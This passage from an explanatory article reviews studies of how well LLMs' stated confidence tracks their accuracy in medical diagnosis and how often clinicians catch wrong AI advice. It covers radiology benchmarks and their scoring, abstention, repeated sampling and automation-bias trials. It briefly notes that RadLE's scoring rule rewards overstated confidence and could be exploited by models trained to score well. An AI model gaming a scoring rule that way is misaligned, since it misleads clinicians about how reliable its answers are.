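| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 59.0% | 63.0% | 73.8% |
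| GPT-4 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.5% | 53.6% | 57.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 58.6% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.5% | 46.0% |

Qwen2-72B's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but it was only 2.1 points more confident when right than when wrong. If its scores followed bell curves with the spread the study reports, a randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 53% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figure would be about 60%.

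Qwen2-72B's average confidence matched its average accuracy, but its confidence was too high on some answers and too low on others. Its stated confidence varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 19 points, while its accuracy changed little with confidence. On a straight-line estimate, answers it gave with 78% confidence would have been right only about 60% of the time, and its less confident answers would have been right more often than it stated.

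Not all of the models were overconfident. GPT-4o's stated confidence was almost 11 points below its accuracy, whereas Qwen2-7B's was almost 30 points above. The researchers report that weaker models tended to be more confident (a correlation of −0.40). With only 12 models, this is a loose tendency, and Qwen2-72B and Gemini were exceptions in opposite directions. The researchers also describe GPT-4o's 5.4-point gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers as the largest, although their figures give Llama-3-70B a gap of 5.9 points. Both gaps are too small to help a clinician much.

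In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (February 2026), Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues asked each of 21 models to choose the more trustworthy of two guideline excerpts for each of 500 written cases and to state its confidence from 0 to 1. Average confidence was 0.747 for right choices and 0.654 for wrong ones. That gap is wider than in the 2025 benchmark, which used a different task, but much of it may come from differences between models. If the more accurate models were also more confident in general, pooling all the choices would produce a gap even if no individual model was more confident in its right choices than in its wrong ones.

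The results for individual models fit this explanation. Only GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner were significantly more confident when they were right. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a right choice would have higher confidence than a wrong one about 75% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 62% for DeepSeek Reasoner. GPT-4.1's result shows that stated confidence can be a somewhat useful sign of correctness.

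The models stated confidence of 0.90 or more in 35.5% of their failures, according to the paper's results section, though its discussion section gives 44.3%. GPT-4.1-Nano did so in 85.1% of its failures and GPT-4o-Mini in 75.7%. Those two figures are alarming, but a clinician cannot use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a choice made with that much confidence is to be wrong without also knowing how often the models were that confident when they were right.

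In a reader study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with an LLM's help. High model confidence tended to accompany correct decisions. The readers made those decisions, so the result reflects both the model's accuracy and how the readers responded to its confidence.

People are often overconfident as well. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in which professionals' accuracy on difficult X-rays fell to about 37% while their confidence stayed very high. A fair test of a model's confidence therefore needs human readers for comparison.

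### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India created Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) to test general-purpose models on difficult scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version in September 2025. That version used 50 cases and compared models with radiologists and trainees. RadLE 2.0 followed in July 2026 with 200 cases and 16 models, and it also scores confidence.

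Suvrankar Datta, who leads the lab, explained the scoring rule in an interview with ReachMD, a medical broadcaster. Each reader, human or model, gives a diagnosis with a confidence level from 0 (a guess) to 4 (very sure), or replies "I don't know". A correct diagnosis adds the confidence level to the reader's score, a wrong one subtracts it, and "I don't know" scores zero. The published totals are out of 2,000, or 10 points per case, so the lab must be converting the levels to a larger scale.

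The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model 758. A hospital buying a model would want to know how it reached its score, because different combinations of accuracy and confidence can produce nearly the same total. A reader who answered all 200 cases with full confidence would score about 758 by getting 69% of them right. Another reader could get almost the same score by diagnosing 76 cases correctly with full confidence and answering "I don't know" to the other 124.

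The rule has a weakness in how it treats moderate confidence. If a reader has a probability *p* of being right and states confidence level *c*, the average score is

*c* × *p* − *c* × (1 − *p*) = *c* × (2*p* − 1)

When *p* is above one half, the bracket is positive, so the best choice is the highest level. When *p* is below one half, the best choice is a score of zero. Levels 1, 2 and 3 never give the best average.

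| Chance of being right | "I don't know" | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

A radiologist who is 60% sure and chooses level 2 earns half as much, on average, as one who claims to be certain. The same holds no matter how the lab converts the levels to 2,000 points, as long as gains and losses stay equal and higher levels are worth more.

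Other scoring rules reward an honest estimate. Under one of them, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the penalty is the squared difference between that value and the stated probability. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

RadLE's weakness matters most if developers train models to score well on it. Even a reader who simply reports how sure they feel, without trying to exploit the scoring rule, could gain or lose points from it. Moderate confidence lowers the score on cases where a reader is more likely to be right than wrong and raises it on the others, so the rule could have widened or narrowed the gap between radiologists and models. The rule does penalise confident guessing, which most tests reward.

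### Where the newest models differ

Models' accuracy on difficult scans has risen quickly. On the first version of RadLE, radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. In November 2025, Datta and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases. It got 51% right through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more extensive reasoning. By July 2026, according to The Decoder, the strongest models were close to the radiologists' accuracy on RadLE 2.0. That version uses a new set of 200 cases, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the gap between models and radiologists has clearly narrowed.

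The gap is wider when scoring takes confidence into account. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but Claude Fable 5 had the best confidence-weighted score. It must have made up for its lower accuracy by declining more cases or by stating less confidence when it was wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best score for handing cases over to a human. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

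Newer models are not always better at declining questions they would get wrong. The Decoder reports that the hallucination rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell by almost half because the model declines more questions, whereas Grok 4.5 hallucinates considerably more than its predecessor although it has more knowledge. A clinic that replaces its model with a more accurate one could therefore receive more confident errors on the cases the new model still gets wrong.

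The evidence on these models is still limited. The lab has so far published only the results of RadLE 2.0, though it has announced a full paper with an analysis of the types of error. The test also concerns diagnosis from images, and a model that overstates its confidence about a scan may behave differently when given a written history and blood results.

### Declining to answer

The most direct remedy is abstention, in which a model declines to answer or hands the case to a human. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better on RadLE 2.0 if they had declined more often. This follows from the scoring rule, under which any answer with less than an even chance of being right loses points on average.

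How well abstention works depends on how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that the model in the invented example withheld all its hedged answers. If it sounded confident in 30% of its wrong answers, it would withhold 70 of the 100 wrong answers, along with 27 right ones. If it sounded confident in 95% of them, it would withhold only five wrong answers, along with the same 27 right ones.

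Doctors still have to spend time on the cases a model hands over, and these are likely to include the difficult ones they most wanted help with. A model could also look very safe by declining almost every case. RadLE's handover score is meant to prevent this by combining how reliable the model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and whether it hands over the right ones.

Someone also has to choose the threshold. RadLE rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones equally, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. A clinician deciding whether to start chemotherapy would want a much higher target. Some errors also do more harm than others. For the 200 radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a radiologist labelled in advance which answer options were unsafe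 or high-risk, so researchers can count dangerous errors separately.

A model may still answer when it is allowed to abstain. In CLEAR, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" only a quarter of the time when the right option was missing.

### Adjusting the numbers

Developers can also correct a model's stated confidence after testing it. If GPT-4's stated confidence averages 84% but 66% of its answers are right, software can lower the displayed figures to match. Omar and colleagues suggest making calibration curves for each model and medical specialty, which would require extensive clinical trials. The correction would improve calibration but not discrimination, because it normally lowers the numbers without changing their order. GPT-4's right and wrong answers would still have almost the same confidence, about 66%.

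Internal probabilities might separate correct answers from incorrect ones better than stated percentages, since they don't depend on what the model writes about itself. Using them requires access that some developers do not give, as well as tests against known diagnoses. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the radiology-model company Harrison.ai, includes confidence estimation and presents the work as preparation for future evaluation towards clinical use. Such an estimate would need to pass the same tests of calibration and discrimination as a stated percentage, preferably run by someone other than the vendor.

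### Asking again

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to ask a model the same question many times and check whether the answers match. Software can group the answers by meaning first, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one diagnosis. If ten runs produce six diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, three of pneumonia and one of pericarditis, the disagreement is a reason to look more closely. Ten runs take ten times the computing of one, and may cause a delay that matters in an emergency department.

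Running a model several times helps with errors that vary from run to run. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving the right diagnosis each time. The majority answer from five independent runs will be right about 84% of the time. But if something in the case leads the model to the same wrong diagnosis 90% of the time, the majority will be wrong in about 99% of such cases, and all five runs will agree on the error 59% of the time. Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, and a learned error or a misleading clue can produce wrong answers that vary little.

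*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small models on 200 questions from each of three medical question sets. Each question was phrased in five ways, ranging from formal academic language to everyday words. Gemma 2, a 2024 model with 2 billion parameters, was the most consistent but had the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5% depending on the question set. On 77 of the 200 MedQA questions, it gave the same wrong answer to all five versions.

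Since Gemma 2 got at most 87 of those 200 questions right, at least 47% of its perfectly consistent answers must have been wrong. Llama 3.2 was less consistent but more accurate, at 49.0% to 65.0%. Much larger models may not fail so often. Hariprasad varied the wording of the question and set the models to give the same response to the same prompt every time. Some clinical software may use that setting to make its output predictable. Repeating a question unchanged would then produce perfect agreement and reveal nothing about uncertainty.

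A model can get similar overall scores on repeated runs while its answers to individual cases change. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50 in its three longer runs on the first RadLE cases, and Datta and colleagues describe its performance as stable. But it could have earned its points on partly different cases each time.

Asking several models avoids faults specific to one of them, but not faults they share. Omar and colleagues warn that combining models with the same kind of miscalibration may amplify it. A misleading clue in the patient's record can also cause errors in more than one model, as the newborn's referral diagnosis may have done with HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

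## How often clinicians catch wrong advice

When a model is confidently wrong and other models agree with it, the clinician may be the only one who can catch the error. Researchers have tested how well clinicians catch wrong advice, using either errors they planted or errors the software made on its own. Clinicians failed to catch between a quarter and four-fifths of the errors, depending on the task and the clinician's experience.

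Those shares do not measure automation bias by themselves, because clinicians make some of the same mistakes without any advice. The part that the advice causes is

effect of wrong advice = error rate with the wrong advice − error rate on the same cases with no advice

If doctors get 60 of 100 cases wrong after reading wrong advice, but would have got 40 wrong unaided, the advice explains 20 of the errors. Several of the studies below compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, which produces a bigger gap because it also includes the help that right advice gives.

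### Suggestions without an explanation

Wrong advice can mislead clinicians even when it contains no prose to persuade them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each scan. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong.

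| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misrated more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. Over all 40 scans, the inexperienced readers would have been right about 62% of the time, less than the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

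The radiologists saw a suggestion on the screen for the readings in both columns, so the table does not show how they would have rated the 12 scans unaided. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can also be hard to tell apart, and a wrong rating is not necessarily a missed cancer.

A newer mammography study did look at missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked a scan as clear. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This lends some support to Karraz and Shahin's untested hypothesis that clinicians look less carefully when software raises no concern.

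*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study of general practitioners, includes an unaided baseline, which Dratsch and colleagues' table lacks. The doctors diagnosed skin lesions, saw a fictitious AI result, and then answered again. When the AI was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, and the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

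Clinicians may catch more errors on a test they read every day. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease care, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught three-quarters of the errors, and the ones they missed led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

### Labels that the patients' outcomes contradict

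In practice, doctors also see how their patients fare, which should eventually expose bad advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether it does in two experiments with 223 doctors in total. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one an unproven drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. An AI label described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since the drug had the same effect in both groups.

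| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness judged for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness judged for "barely sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
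| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' estimates of the drug's effectiveness were almost exactly right for the "barely sensitive" patients but too high for the others. In the second, they thought a useless drug worked in both groups.

When doctors followed the labels, they made the labels harder to disprove. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the "barely sensitive" patients, only because more of the first group received a drug that worked. To a doctor who watched overall recoveries, the labels would have seemed correct. The doctors also left only about 3 of their 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn what happened without the drug. This does not explain the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctor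 did.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label may have been reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. The effect may not be specific to AI, because members of the public had behaved the same way in the group's earlier experiments, before the researchers began attributing the labels to an AI. In the first experiment, neither a doctor's attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. A hospital therefore could not assume that scepticism about AI would protect its doctors from this effect.

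### Written advice with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of free-text advice with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, as well as ordinary references. Twenty-two doctors received error-free recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next diagnostic steps.

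| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors did no harm on those three, the doctors given flawed advice made the right first-choice diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong, well below 90.5%. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the doctors who read the flawed advice probably did worse than 62%.

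The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap may reflect help that the second group missed rather than harm from the planted errors. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows that it did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but not whether it helped. The sample was also small. *Trust or Verify*, the trial's registered protocol, lists 50 participants, but the results include only 44. The same research team has since tested a behavioural nudge meant to reduce this kind of reliance.

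Planted errors may also be easier for doctors to notice than a model's own errors. A researcher who alters a sound recommendation can put the error in an easy case, whereas a model's own errors are more likely to occur in cases that doctors also find hard.

### A copilot that made its own mistakes

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) covers naturally occurring errors and includes an unaided comparison group. In the spring of 2025, 13 family doctors from the Madrid health service held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. GPT-4o played the patients, using 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons for them, and questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant ran without showing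 the doctors its output, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion. For right suggestions, each denominator is the total minus the number of wrong suggestions.

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was wrong | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Suggestion was right | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) |

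When doctors did not see the assistant's wrong suggestions, they made the same mistakes 40.4% of the time. Most of the 29 matching errors in the assisted consultations would therefore probably have happened without the software. Showing the suggestion raised agreement by 16.5 points when it was wrong and by 17.6 points when it was right. On these figures, the doctors could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

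The sample is too small to be sure what effect the wrong suggestions had. After adjustment, the increase was 17.0 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 36.8. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore describe overreliance only as possible.

Many doctors whose diagnosis differed from the assistant's wrong suggestion were also wrong. When the assistant was wrong, the published counts imply that the doctor's first diagnosis was correct in at most 6 of 51 consultations with the suggestion shown and at most 14 of 47 with it hidden.

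Overall, the doctors still did better with the assistant. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment for the mix of doctors and cases, the right one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The first diagnosis alone was right more often with the assistant (57% versus 47.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. The unassisted doctors also could not look anything up, which put them at a disadvantage compared with doctors in an ordinary clinic.

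### Drafts of messages to patients

Reviewing a draft differs from making a diagnosis because the text already exists, and sending it takes less effort than rewriting it. In a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

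According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since 45% of 20 is nine, at least four doctors must have edited each flawed draft without fixing the error. An edited message therefore doesn't prove that a doctor checked its medical content. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

The simulation did not include flawed drafts by human colleagues, so it cannot show whether doctors would have caught more errors in those. Its four drafts also covered little of the range of possible errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a real patient portal in which errors and superfluous details in the AI's drafts gave doctors more editing to do, which is consistent with a continuing need to check. This editing is evidence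 of the errors doctors noticed, but it is not much evidence about the ones they sent to patients.

### Expert reviewers

Specialists who have time and are told specifically to look for errors also miss some. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists grade 1,200 answers to simulated patients' questions about their scan reports. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024 or 2025. The radiologists had instructions to put safety and accuracy before fluency, and to give the lowest mark to any answer with a clinically significant error, however professional it sounded.

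Even so, each radiologist at first missed an average of 12.4% of the deficiencies. The three radiologists and a senior colleague then reviewed 65 disputed answers alongside comments from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had graded the same answers and cited passages from the reports. They lowered their marks for 10 answers after recognising serious hallucinations or omissions. In one case, about a patient with an injury, they disagreed at first and then unanimously gave the answer the lowest mark. Shin and colleagues think the answer's professional tone had misled them.

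In the audit, the radiologists adopted Gemini's reasoning in 90.2% of the disputed cases, and their agreement with one another rose from 0.126 to 0.846 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers take this as a sign that the comments helped experts see what was there, but automation bias would produce the same result. The panel did overrule Gemini in six cases, but the test would have been more convincing if some of the comments had been deliberately wrong. The 12.4% figure is uncertain for the same reason, because Gemini helped set the standard that the first marks failed to meet.

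Ben-Shitrit and colleagues found in a 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* that expert reviewers' satisfaction did not track accuracy, so approval is a poor substitute for checking the advice.

The most encouraging evidence about oversight comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AMIE, an experimental Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Subspecialists who did not know which assessments AMIE had assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and missing important content in 17.8% and 37.4% respectively.

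The cardiologists reported a likely clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of AMIE's cases and no hallucination in 91.6%. In one case AMIE's output included a made-up abnormality of the heart muscle, which AMIE retracted after a cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "most often identified" when a cardiologist oversees the system.

The study's data cannot establish how often cardiologists catch wrong advice, because the count consists of hallucinations they noticed. The main results include no independent count of the ones they missed. The cardiologists also answered a question about hallucinations after every case, which may have made them more watchful than they would be in a busy clinic. The subspecialists' blinded marks are better evidence of AMIE's overall effect, and they show that its errors did not cancel out its benefits.

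### Right advice that clinicians do not use

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

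The doctors would have scored about 16 points higher if they had copied the model's own answers. Many doctors may never have seen equally good advice, because they wrote their own prompts while the researchers prepared the one for GPT-4's solo attempt, so the gap does not show that they read those answers and rejected them. The score also included written reasoning, and a model can produce a thorough written argument with less effort than a doctor short of time.

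Results also depend on the task. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on five patient-management cases by 6.5%. In the Madrid simulation, the assistant displayed the right suggestion in 89 consultations, and doctors gave a different first diagnosis in 16 of them.

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a Japanese study of 20 doctors, half of whom had to decide for every case whether to trust the AI's advice. They judged correctly in 61.5% of 200 answers, not much better than chance. Their diagnoses were right 54.5% of the time when they had judged the AI correctly and 20.8% of the time when they had not. Overall, they were no more accurate than the doctors who had not been asked to judge it (41.5% against 46%), probably because recognising wrong advice requires much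 of the same knowledge as making the diagnosis.

### When a team that misses most errors still does better

A clinician can miss most of a model's errors and still be more accurate with the model than without it. Suppose a clinician working alone gets 70% of cases right. With the model, the clinician is right in 90% of cases when its advice is right but in only 30% when it is wrong, and so misses 70% of the model's errors.

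Suppose the model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. With its advice, the clinician gets 765 of those 850 right, compared with 595 alone, a gain of 170. In the 150 cases where the model is wrong, the clinician gets 45 right with the advice, compared with 105 alone, a loss of 60. Overall, the clinician gets 810 cases right with the advice and 700 without it.

| Model's accuracy | Right after right advice | Right after wrong advice | Team's total per 1,000 | Clinician alone |
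|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 765 | 45 | 810 | 700 |
| 67% | 600 | 100 | 700 | 700 |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 600 | 700 |

The benefit disappears when the model's accuracy falls to two-thirds. Right advice raises the clinician's accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, so the model must give two right answers for every wrong one to break even. If the clinician caught no errors, the break-even accuracy would be about 78%.

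The model can also do more harm than good at the same accuracy. If each error the model causes does about three times as much harm as each one it prevents, the 60 lost answers outweigh the 170 gained. This could happen if the model tended to miss emergencies and help with minor complaints.

In this example, the model alone would get 850 answers right, 40 more than the team, because the clinician corrects 45 of its errors but changes 85 of its right answers to wrong ones. A clinician improves on the model only by correcting more answers than they make wrong. This is one way to interpret Goh and colleagues' result, subject to the reservation about prompts.

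Real studies have come out on both sides of the break-even point. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021) tested an older AI system that gave doctors a list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one in half of the cases. In those cases, doctors with the list were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for doctors without it. When the list left out the right diagnosis, doctors with it did worse, at 30.7% against 38.6%. Overall, doctors were right in 57.4% of cases with the list and 56.3% without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, but taken at face value they mean the list had to include the right diagnosis in about 41% of cases for doctors to break even.

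Written advice from DeepSeek-R1 had a clearer net benefit in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), in which doctors classified deposits in the neck arteries from scan reports. Across 800 readings by junior doctors, their most common error fell from 88 readings to 21 with the model's help, but 33 readings changed from right to wrong. Most of these new errors concerned borderline categories or ambiguous reports.

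An average gain can hide a loss on some kinds of cases. In the Madrid simulation, the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points on the easiest. Some of that contrast comes from the method, because the researchers ranked difficulty by how the unassisted doctors had done, with only about three unassisted consultations per case. A case that all three happened to get right counted as easy, and the assisted doctors could then only match them or do worse. A fair test would rank the cases by the results of doctors outside the comparison. If the loss on easy cases is real, it occurs where doctors need the least help, and they could avoid much of it by consulting the software only when they are unsure.

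## What wording and explanations add to the clinician's difficulty

The mammography studies showed that even a bare suggestion can mislead clinicians. To measure what wording and explanations add, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its presentation. Few have done this with clinicians. In the experiment that came closest, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step explanation as with almost no explanation. They accepted them far more often when the wrong diagnosis came first in a list of five.

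### Fluency bias and automation bias

Fluency bias is the tendency to judge a statement truer because it is easy to read. Automation bias depends on the source of the advice. Karraz and Shahin describe it as a way of saving effort, in which the clinician substitutes the software's output for their own analysis. A bare category on a screen can cause automation bias and a colleague's well-written letter can cause fluency bias, but an LLM's advice could cause both at once. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* similarly notes that generative AI supplies explanations as well as recommendations, and that a fluent explanation may add credibility even when the reasoning is weak.

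An experiment could separate the effects of wording and explanations by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis in four versions. The invented numbers below are the shares of doctors who accept the diagnosis in each version.

| | Rough notes | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a colleague's advice | 30% | 40% |
| Labelled as an AI system's advice | 45% | 55% |

Here, polished wording adds 10 points and the AI label adds 15, and neither effect depends on the other. The researchers would also need to test correct advice in both styles. If polish raised acceptance of correct and incorrect advice equally, doctors would be more trusting but no worse at telling the two apart.

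Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Such a study may exist, because one person selected the studies and the search was not exhaustive. The review cites an experiment that resembles one half of the design above. Physicians received the same incorrect advice from a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A special trust in machines therefore can't explain their mistakes, but the wording of the advice may or may not have contributed.

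### Four ways presentation could mislead

The idea behind fluency bias comes from psychology. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance, but not the others. If the same happens in medicine, doctors should accept a wrong diagnosis more often when it is written in clear prose than when it is written clumsily. However, doctors can check a diagnosis against the patient's chart, whereas most people have no information to help them judge a statement about a Chilean town.

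Another proposed mechanism is the confidence heuristic, the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. This is often sensible with people, since those who know more about a subject tend to be surer of it. If doctors use the heuristic, assertive advice should persuade more of them than hedged advice with the same content. The heuristic would mislead them most with models whose confidence barely differs between right and wrong answers. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, German trainees in general practice described LLM answers that seemed highly certain until they challenged the model. One trainee described "a false sense of security" when the model's answer matched their own idea. The study shows that some doctors are aware of the risk, but it did not measure the effect on their decisions.

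A ready explanation may also replace the clinician's own search for alternatives. Clinicians would then think of fewer diagnoses and do worst when the advice left out the right one. In the 2021 trial of AI-generated lists, doctors did slightly worse with a list than without one, though chance could explain the difference.

Finally, a long rationale takes more time to check than a one-line answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) describes a related paradox, in which users must already know the right answer to be sure of not being misled. But an explanation can also make checking quicker. A doctor who reads "pulmonary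 embolism, because the D-dimer is high" can check one laboratory value, instead of searching the chart as they would if given only "pulmonary embolism". So the theory does not settle whether explanations help or harm overall.

### The same cases in three formats

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with clinicians. In it, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each typed a diagnosis for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, with no time limit. Each case consisted of a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan.

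The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains for those who saw only the answer (5.0 points) or the list (2.5 points) were small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the answer, though the interval barely excluded zero (0.3 to 14.2).

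Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. Their results for right and wrong diagnoses support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of diagnoses. In the table, "followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's or, when GPT-4 gave a list, the first diagnosis on it.

| | Bare answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
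|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Right diagnosis followed, explanation correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis followed, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

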